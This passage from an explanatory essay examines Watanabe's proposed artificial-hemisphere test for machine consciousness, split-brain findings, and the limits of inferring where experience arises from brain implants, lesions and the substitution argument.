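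In *How to Catch an AI Zombie*, Schneider presents the chip test as one part of a provisional framework that also includes a measure based on IIT and a conversation test for AI systems.

### What split-brain patients show

Watanabe's test replaces a much larger part, an entire cerebral hemisphere. He chose this part because of people whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected from each other.

Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, yet people see one continuous scene. According to *The Psychologist*, the hemispheres share information through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, and through some smaller connections. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading.

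Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues studied patients after this operation. Gazzaniga recalls in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998) that visual information no longer passed between the two sides of the brain. The encyclopedia entry *Split brain* describes an experiment in which patients looked at the centre of a board while bulbs flashed on both sides of it. When the researchers asked what they had seen, the patients described only the lights on the right.

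The left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, had received input only from the lights on the right. The right hemisphere controls the left hand. According to the traditional account, as summarised in Discover, patients can report something on the left with their left hand but not with their right. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1981 for his work on these patients.

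More recent results have complicated this conclusion. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients saw objects at various places on a screen and had to say whether an object had appeared, show where it was, and sometimes name it (Neuroscience News, *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*).

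Like earlier patients, those tested by Pinto and colleagues could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. But they were aware of objects on both sides, whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. The researchers infer that the operation divides perception but not consciousness.

The results have other possible explanations. Connections below the cortex survive the operation and might give the speaking hemisphere rough information about what is on the other side. One hemisphere can also pick up cues from movements that the other one starts. With only two patients, it is hard to know how typical the results are. Still, the results make it less certain that each hemisphere has a separate visual experience, as Watanabe's test assumes.

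### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Watanabe presented the test in a 2014 talk and set it out in a 2022 book, *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness*. He argues that watching a machine's behaviour or examining its workings cannot establish whether it is conscious, because an unconscious machine might look the same. The remaining option is for someone to connect their own brain to the machine and try "seeing for ourselves" (Watanabe, 2024, *Creating Conscious Machines*).

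The machine would be a spiking neural network, a simulation in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses as living ones do. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes how Watanabe would build it. Researchers would cut a dead person's brain into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the connections between the neurons. The images would not show exactly how strong each connection should be, so the researchers would train the network, for instance on a lifetime's worth of video.

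Surgeons would then cut the three fibre bundles that join the two sides of the cortex (the corpus callosum and the much smaller anterior and posterior commissures). They would insert a flat array with electrodes on both faces into the gap. A coating of biological tissue would help the cut fibres grow onto the array and attach to it. Watanabe wants the array to read from and write to each fibre independently, according to the University of Tokyo's *Information on Regular Admission*. He thinks electrodes placed in the cortex, like those in present visual prostheses, are too imprecise for this.

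The person's left hemisphere would now exchange signals with an artificial right hemisphere, which would process the left half of the scene. The researchers would ask whether the person saw both halves. According to the abstract of a lecture, OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the test is passed if the two halves appear "as a unified whole".

Watanabe's argument depends on what he calls the "master-master" arrangement of the hemispheres, in which each hemisphere produces the visual experience of its own half of the scene and neither assembles the whole picture from what the other sends. If so, the living left hemisphere can produce only the right half of the view. If the person also sees the left half, only the machine could be producing it. In an interview with Tada (2022), Watanabe said that we would then have to conclude that consciousness had emerged in the machine and joined our own.

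This test has an advantage over the chip test for studying location, because a small piece of cortex probably can't have an experience by itself, but the split-brain evidence suggests that a hemisphere might. Researchers could also change the design of the artificial hemisphere, for example by leaving out the counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, or by feeding the camera's signals straight into the counterparts of later visual areas without a V1. If Watanabe's reasoning is sound, the designs that let the person see the left half would show which parts a simulated hemisphere needs, though a living one might not need the same parts.

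### Whether the living hemisphere could produce the whole view

The living hemisphere might itself generate the left half of the view from the machine's signals. Signals from a camera and a processor already produce visual experiences in users of cortical prostheses, and nobody supposes that the processor sees. The machine hemisphere, though far more sophisticated, could likewise supply signals without seeing anything.

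People who lose a hemisphere also lose sight in the opposite half of the visual field, which Watanabe can cite as evidence that one hemisphere doesn't normally produce both halves. But the remaining hemisphere no longer receives visual signals from the other side, and the same is largely true in split-brain patients. Neither group shows what a living hemisphere would do if it received rich signals through the corpus callosum.

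The phosphenes in GY's blind half-field, and the figures that some people with hemianopia see whole across the midline, suggest that a hemisphere can contribute to experience in the half of the visual field that the other hemisphere normally handles. They don't show that it could produce half of a scene such as a landscape.

#### The argument from detail

In the abstract of his 2014 talk, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, Watanabe answers that the signals crossing between the hemispheres carry too little detail. He assumes that the neurons involved are largely "stimulus-invariant", meaning they respond in much the same way to different versions of the same thing. Two similar faces might then produce the same signals. If the person saw a difference between the faces, the living hemisphere could not have detected it from those signals,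 so the experience must have arisen in the machine.

The difficulty is that the person has to report the difference. If the living left hemisphere controls speech and receives exactly the same signals for both faces, it has no basis for describing them differently. If the person does describe a difference, information about it must have reached the living hemisphere, which could have used it to produce the experience. The machine could report the difference by controlling the left hand, but Watanabe has already rejected reports from a machine as evidence.

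Watanabe acknowledges that his case appears to violate the laws of physics, and thinks the same thing probably happens in every healthy brain. He proposes that the average activity of neurons supplies the content of an experience, while small chaotic fluctuations around that average are consciousness itself. In his account, any change in the average sends a wave of fluctuations through both hemispheres. Nobody could in practice work backwards from the wave to its cause, so he says it doesn't transmit information in the normal sense.

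This doesn't solve the problem, because the person can report the difference only if the fluctuations affect what the person says. Fluctuations that do so are signals that the living hemisphere receives and might turn into an experience.

People might also feel that they saw the left half in full detail when they did not. The living hemisphere could receive a rough outline and get each detail from the machine only when the person attended to it. Ordinary sight similarly seems sharp all over, although it is sharp only at the centre of gaze. A report of a rich and unified view would therefore not show that the person experienced all of the detail at once.

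As Udell and Schwitzgebel's imaginary module illustrates, an accurate artificial hemisphere would send the living one the same signals as a conscious hemisphere, so the person would judge that they saw both halves whether or not the machine felt anything. The result would still be astonishing, and might reasonably make people more confident that the machine was conscious. *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases* treats all such tests as procedures that justify more confidence but never put the answer beyond doubt. This describes Watanabe's test better than his own claim that we "must conclude" that the machine is conscious.

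### Control conditions that could help

Researchers could make the result easier to interpret by changing one part of the arrangement at a time.

| Control | If the person still sees the left half | If the person no longer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the link | The living hemisphere can fill in that half by itself | The experience depends on signals from the machine |
| Replace the network with a simple program that turns the camera's image into signals | The network's proposed mechanism of consciousness is unnecessary | The network matters, perhaps only because it sends better signals |
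| Switch off the network and play back signals recorded earlier | The network need not be running at the time | Two-way exchange matters, which fits either explanation |
| Silence the visual areas of the living hemisphere that receive the signals | Those areas are not producing the experience | They either produce it or pass it on for report |

Silencing the receiving areas would test the rival explanation most directly. The person should then go blind on the right. If they still described the left half, the living visual cortex could hardly be producing that experience. The signals would need another route to the areas that control speech, however, and those areas might be producing the experience instead. Descriptions of shapes and colours on the left from a person with no working visual cortex on either side would still be much better evidence for Watanabe's view than the same descriptions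 from a person whose living hemisphere was intact.

Watanabe has proposed his own control, which needs no artificial hemisphere. Researchers would cut the connections between an animal's two hemispheres and reconnect the hemispheres through an artificial link. The animal would then judge whether pictures on the left and right matched. If it succeeded with the full link but failed when the link filtered out the fluctuations, Watanabe would count this as strong support for his theory.

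The experiment would avoid doubt about whether the tissue can support consciousness, because it would start with tissue that already can. However, a filter that removed the fluctuations might also remove information the animal needed, so researchers would have to compare it with a filter that removed as much of some other part of the signal. Matching objects across the midline is also a poor measure of unified experience, because Pinto and colleagues' patients could not do it but still reported being aware of both sides.

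### The missing hardware

The chip test requires a device that can do the work of a piece of human cortex, and none exists. Watanabe's test requires one that can do the work of half a brain, and a connection unlike any that surgeons have implanted. The corpus callosum contains roughly 200 million fibres, while the largest visual prosthesis in the Illinois trial has 512 electrodes. Cut nerve fibres in the adult brain also regrow very poorly, so the coating on the array would have to overcome a problem that researchers trying to repair spinal cords have long failed to solve.

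In 2022 Watanabe estimated that the hardware could be ready in about a decade. He told Research Features that the harder task would be tuning the simulated network until its activity resembled that of a mammal's brain. Nobody has yet mapped all the connections in a human brain for such a network to start from. His University of Tokyo laboratory's list of publications up to 2026 includes experiments on rats and simulations of the visual part of a fruit fly's brain, but no interface between hemispheres.

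Watanabe plans to test the interface on animals first and eventually on himself. Unless he already needed the operation for epilepsy, a surgeon would have to cut the main connections of a healthy brain, with no way to restore them if the array failed.

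## What results from implants can and cannot establish about location

Even if engineers overcame these obstacles and built a device that could take over from a piece of visual cortex, the person's report afterwards would be hard to interpret. If the device is a perfect functional equivalent, the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person says the same things whether or not the experience is gone. If the device is imperfect, the person may report a change, but the cause may be a function the device fails to perform rather than the loss of living tissue. The first problem is also why Schneider's chip test would convince few skeptics.

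### Putting numbers on the dilemma

Take the hypothesis that the experience of colour needs the living tissue of one particular area, and give it a probability of 0.5. Surgeons replace the area, and the person reports that colours look the same. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

0.5 × p / (0.5 × p + 0.5 × q),

where p is the probability of an unchanged report if the hypothesis is true, and q is its probability if the hypothesis is false. Let q be 0.95, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that a loose contact or a surgical mishap changes the report.

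With a perfect equivalent, p is also 0.95, because the same signals lead to the same report. The probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.5, so the operation provides no evidence about it.

Now suppose people who lost the experience would notice and report the loss 80 per cent of the time. Then p is 0.2, and the probability falls to about 0.17. The surgery and the person's words are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the assumption about noticing and reporting.

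A crude device creates the opposite problem, because its poor signals can change the person's report even if living tissue doesn't matter. Suppose they would do so 60 per cent of the time. If the tissue does matter, and people notice a lost experience 80 per cent of the time, the probability of a changed report rises to 0.92. A report that colours look washed out then raises the probability that the tissue matters only from 0.5 to 0.61. If the device's faults changed the report just 5 per cent of the time, the same report would raise that probability to 0.94. But the more closely a device copies the tissue's output, the harder it is to justify the assumption that people would notice a lost experience 80 per cent of the time.

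Repeating the operation on more people adds little evidence. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that colour experience needs the tissue. If it does, the researcher thinks it equally likely that people would notice the loss 80 per cent of the time and that the device would leave them unable to notice it. One report of unchanged colour lowers the probability that colour needs the tissue to 0.38, and a hundred lower it only to 0.33. By then the researcher can dismiss the possibility that colour needs the tissue and people can tell when it is missing, but the reports don't count against the possibility that colour needs the tissue and nobody can tell.

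### Whether people would notice

The best evidence on whether people notice a lost experience comes from people who have lost part of their sight after a stroke. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* (Howard and Rowe, 2018) reviews three studies in which 62, 19 and 16 per cent of patients were unaware of the loss or did not complain of it. *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke* reports that most of a British group of stroke survivors were aware of their loss and 10 per cent had no symptoms. If people failed to notice a lost experience at these rates after a replacement, an unchanged report would lower the probability from 0.5 to between 0.39 and 0.10.

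It is therefore realistic to assume that 80 per cent of stroke patients notice their loss, and careful questioning might raise that rate. Howard and Rowe include a study of 32 patients that attributes unawareness mostly to a failure to discover the loss, and only occasionally to severe neglect or cognitive impairment. A volunteer told to look for gaps would probably be more likely to notice one.

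Some people deny a loss even when others point it out. *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old man who could not see in the upper half of his visual field after a stroke but insisted that his sight was normal. He responded faster to a stimulus in the lower half when an identical one appeared in the upper half, so his brain was still processing some of what he could not see. Whether people are aware of a loss also depends on what they have lost. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* cites a study in which all 17 patients with neglect were unaware of it, although the patients with right-sided brain damage were, as a group, aware of their problems with movement.

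Healthy people can miss large changes too. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a virtual reality experiment in which researchers removed the colour from everything except the area around the viewer's gaze. Many viewers did not notice, and some remained unaware when less than 5 per cent of the scene was still in colour. But *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* found that people whose colour judgements got worse away from the centre of gaze were well aware of it. People may be better at noticing a deficit when a task draws their attention to it.

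Unlike a perfect replacement, however, all these losses change the signals in the brain. Researchers could briefly silence an area with no device replacing it and measure how often people noticed, but this would only set an upper limit on how often they would notice with the device working.

Schwitzgebel lists "luminosity" among the features that might be essential to consciousness, meaning that anyone who has an experience knows about it or is in a position to know. He doubts that anyone can establish this, and even if it is true, it does not follow that someone who lacks an experience can tell that they lack it.

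Schneider and Mandik's suggestion that a part without experience would work differently does not support the assumption either. A device that worked differently would not be a perfect equivalent, and a changed report might reflect any of the effects it fails to reproduce.

### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, raise a similar problem for theories of consciousness in general. To test a theory, researchers take data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, and work out what the theory predicts the system is experiencing. They then infer what it is actually experiencing from reports or other behaviour, and a mismatch counts against the theory.

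A substitution replaces the system with another that gives the same reports but works differently inside. Researchers infer the same experience from the reports, but the theory's prediction changes. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small circuits, each of which could count eight coins at a tollbooth and then open the gate. They turn the same inputs into the same outputs, but IIT assigns them different causal structures and therefore different experiences, if they have any. Researchers relying on behaviour would have to infer the same experience for all three, so the theory's predictions could not all match what they inferred.

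Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data and the reports can vary independently, every possible report allows a substitution, meaning a change in the internal data that changes the experience the theory predicts but leaves the report the same. The proof assumes only that the theory doesn't predict the same experience for everything. It follows that either the theory is already false or every inference from a report is wrong. If the two are strictly dependent, as when a theory equates experience with what a person can report, the theory's predictions can never conflict with the reports, so no experiment can test it.

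A perfect replacement part would be a substitution inside a living person, so the replies to the argument also bear on implants.

Ganesh (2020) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that different internal workings need not lead to different predictions. Two artificial networks can have different numbers of internal units but go through the same functional states, and a theory based only on those states makes the same prediction for both. Hoel (2025) answers in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that such a theory is untestable, because its predictions change only when the outputs do.

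Hoel's answer works against theories based only on inputs and outputs, but many functionalists also care about the steps in between. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, illustrate this with Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a huge table. Functionalists can deny that Blockhead thinks, because it doesn't process information in the right way. The substitution argument does threaten theories that include the steps between input and output, but Usher and colleagues conclude that it proves too much, since it would make much of ordinary cognitive science unscientific.

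They would test theories on humans first, using first-person evidence as well as behaviour and brain activity. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, similarly argues that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while a substituted system would have no such check. Kleiner and Hoel object that relying only on humans would rule out animal behaviour as evidence. They add that substitutions may be possible within a human brain, for example through magnetic stimulation.

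Testing theories on humans lets researchers rely on evidence from people whose cortex is intact, such as reports of phosphenes. It helps less when an implant replaces part of the cortex. A healthy adult's reports are trustworthy because of a first-person check, and it is unclear whether someone with an artificial V1 still has that check, which is what the test is meant to determine.

Hoel also questions whether a human brain can have a complete substitute. Brains keep learning, so their responses to the same input change, and a fixed system could not keep matching them. Hoel thinks that theories that tie consciousness to continual learning can escape the dilemma. To remain a substitute, an implant that matched the old tissue on the day of surgery would also have to learn as the tissue would have. If it did not, the person's reports might slowly change because of lost function.

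The substitution argument is a much smaller problem for evidence from stimulation and damage than for evidence from replacement. The argument relies on systems whose internal workings can change without affecting their reports, but applying current to the fusiform face area changes both the brain's activity and what the patient says.

### Parts that are dispensable but did contribute

Even if an experience clearly survived the loss of a brain area, the area might still have contributed to it beforehand. This can happen when either of two circuits is enough. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, describe an example from research on monkeys. Losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, disrupts eye movements only briefly, but losing both causes lasting problems. A researcher who removed only one, whichever it was, could easily conclude,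 wrongly, that it contributed little.

People can also do the same task in different ways. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* gives the example of reading aloud, which a person can do by recognising whole words or by converting letters into sounds. If brain damage disrupts the first method, the second can often take over. Even without damage, different people may use different circuits for the same task. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* cites a study in which native speakers of Chinese and English did simple sums equally well but with markedly different patterns of brain activity.

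Doing a task equally well does not mean having the same experience, though. For example, sounding out a word feels different from recognising it at a glance.

#### How quickly other circuits compensate

Brains can compensate for a silenced area within an hour or so, as Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues found in four monkeys (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022). In one hemisphere, the researchers used drugs to silence an area of the parietal cortex that helps weigh visual evidence. Two of the monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered with an eye movement.

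At first the monkeys avoided choosing the target on the opposite side. In sessions with a clear bias, they were right about 60 per cent of the time when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80 to 100 per cent for the other side. The bias usually disappeared almost completely within 500 trials, although the neurons remained silent. Two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment, so they had learned to compensate in the practised task but not in general. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that neurons can play a causal role in a task without being necessary for it.

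Compensation can be faster still. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that suppressing small groups of neurons in the motion area MT (V5) biased monkeys' choices and their confidence. But when the moving stimulus and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, the suppression had little effect. This weakens one argument against the prefrontal cortex, because a two-second pulse of current could be long enough for other neurons to compensate.

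Sudden silencing can also make an area seem more important than it is. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird whose behaviour suffered when researchers silenced a region of its forebrain. The silencing had indirectly affected activity in an area further along the pathway, and the behaviour recovered once that area adjusted. In humans, temporary and permanent losses can have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite work in which lasting damage to the frontal eye field made people worse at suppressing eye movements, while magnetic stimulation meant to disrupt the same area made people better at it.

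#### What changes after injury or implantation

Researchers disagree about how far brain tissue takes on new functions after an injury. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) re-examine the classic studies and doubt that tissue takes on new functions. *Stable Cortical Body Maps Before and After Arm Amputation* reports brain scans of three adults before an amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The areas that responded when they moved their lips or their hand (after the amputation, the phantom hand) stayed much the same. This is evidence against the idea, which Hurley and Noë used to explain phantom sensations, that signals from the face take over the arm's part of the touch cortex.

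If Makin and Krakauer are right, people who recover an ability may rely on circuits that could already partly support it. Abilities would then survive more often because several circuits were each sufficient for them, and less often because the brain rewired. Either way, an ability that survives the loss of an area doesn't show what that area did before.

The problem affects implant research in particular because few participants have typical brains. Blindness may have altered the visual cortex long before surgery, and *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* notes that seizures can damage the cortex and so cause it to reorganise. Months of using an implant may change the brain further. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing people as soon as the device works, retesting them over time, and switching the device off for comparison. If an experience is present from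 the start, that is better evidence that the lost part was unnecessary at that time than if the experience returns after six months of practice. Even then, a second circuit may already have been able to do the lost part's job.

### Whether an experience has a location finer than a network

Looking for the one area where an experience arises may be a mistake. Several of the main theories link experience to networks, loops or sets of interacting parts rather than to single areas. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how researchers who map behaviour have also given up expecting one necessary and sufficient area for each function, and experience could lack such an area too.

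If conscious experience depends on a network of brain areas, an electrode that evokes a phosphene shows that stimulation at that site can affect the network. If silencing an area abolishes an experience, the area is either a part the network needs at that moment or an outside source of something it needs. If the experience survives the loss of an area, the network can work without that area, though the area may still have been part of it. On this view, as on Mogensen's holism, replacing one area with an implant would reveal little about whether experience needs living tissue.

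Location would still matter, because researchers would have to find out which areas belong to the network. Particular features of an experience could also depend on small parts of the network. For example, the visual experience of Koch's patient A.R. could have arisen from a large network even though his colour vision in one quarter of the visual field depended on one small patch.

Network explanations can fit almost any result after the fact unless theorists say in advance which connections matter. Researchers could then block the connection between two areas while keeping activity within each area as normal as possible. A change in experience would favour the network view over the view that activity within one area is enough. The experiment with timed magnetic pulses over V5 and early visual cortex came close to this, but the second pulse disturbed the early visual cortex itself as well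 as its communication with V5.

### Interpreting each kind of result

Each kind of implant result has its own main rival explanation.

| Result | Example | What it supports | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience evoked by current | Phosphenes from electrodes in V1 | Activity starting at the site is enough if the rest of the brain is working | The current's effects spread, and the experience arises elsewhere |
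| Experience abolished by silencing or damage | Blindness in part of the visual field after damage to V1 | The experience depended on the site at that time | The site only supplied other areas, or its sudden loss disrupted them |
| Experience preserved after bypass | Phosphenes in people whose optic nerves do not work | The bypassed part's normal activity is unnecessary for that experience | The part still provides background input, or another circuit has taken over |
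| Experience preserved after replacement | Hearing with a cochlear implant; no example yet in human cortex | The original tissue is unnecessary if something else does its work | The replacement produces the same reports without the same experience |
| Activity correlated with experience | Stronger activity in higher visual areas when people notice a faint picture | The site is a candidate for part of the experience | The activity leads to the experience or follows from it, which tasks without a report only partly rule out |

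Several results that agree can be weaker evidence than they seem. The optic nerve fits the evoked, abolished and correlated rows of the table, because a relay should produce those three results as easily as a site of experience does. If each result has a probability of 0.9 whether a structure is a relay or a site of experience, then a starting probability of 0.5 that it is a site of experience is still 0.5 after all three results.

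A successful bypass can help distinguish whether an area is only a relay or a site of the experience. Suppose the experience would survive a bypass 60 per cent of the time if the area is only a relay, and 10 per cent if it is a site, because another circuit might be enough to produce the experience. Survival then lowers the probability that the area is a site from 0.5 to 0.14. These figures are illustrative, but it is reasonable to expect survival to be more likely if the area is only a relay, as long as the bypass delivers usable signals to the areas beyond.

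A failed bypass is much weaker evidence, because the stimulation may have been inadequate. GY, for example, saw phosphenes in his blind field only when researchers stimulated both hemispheres.
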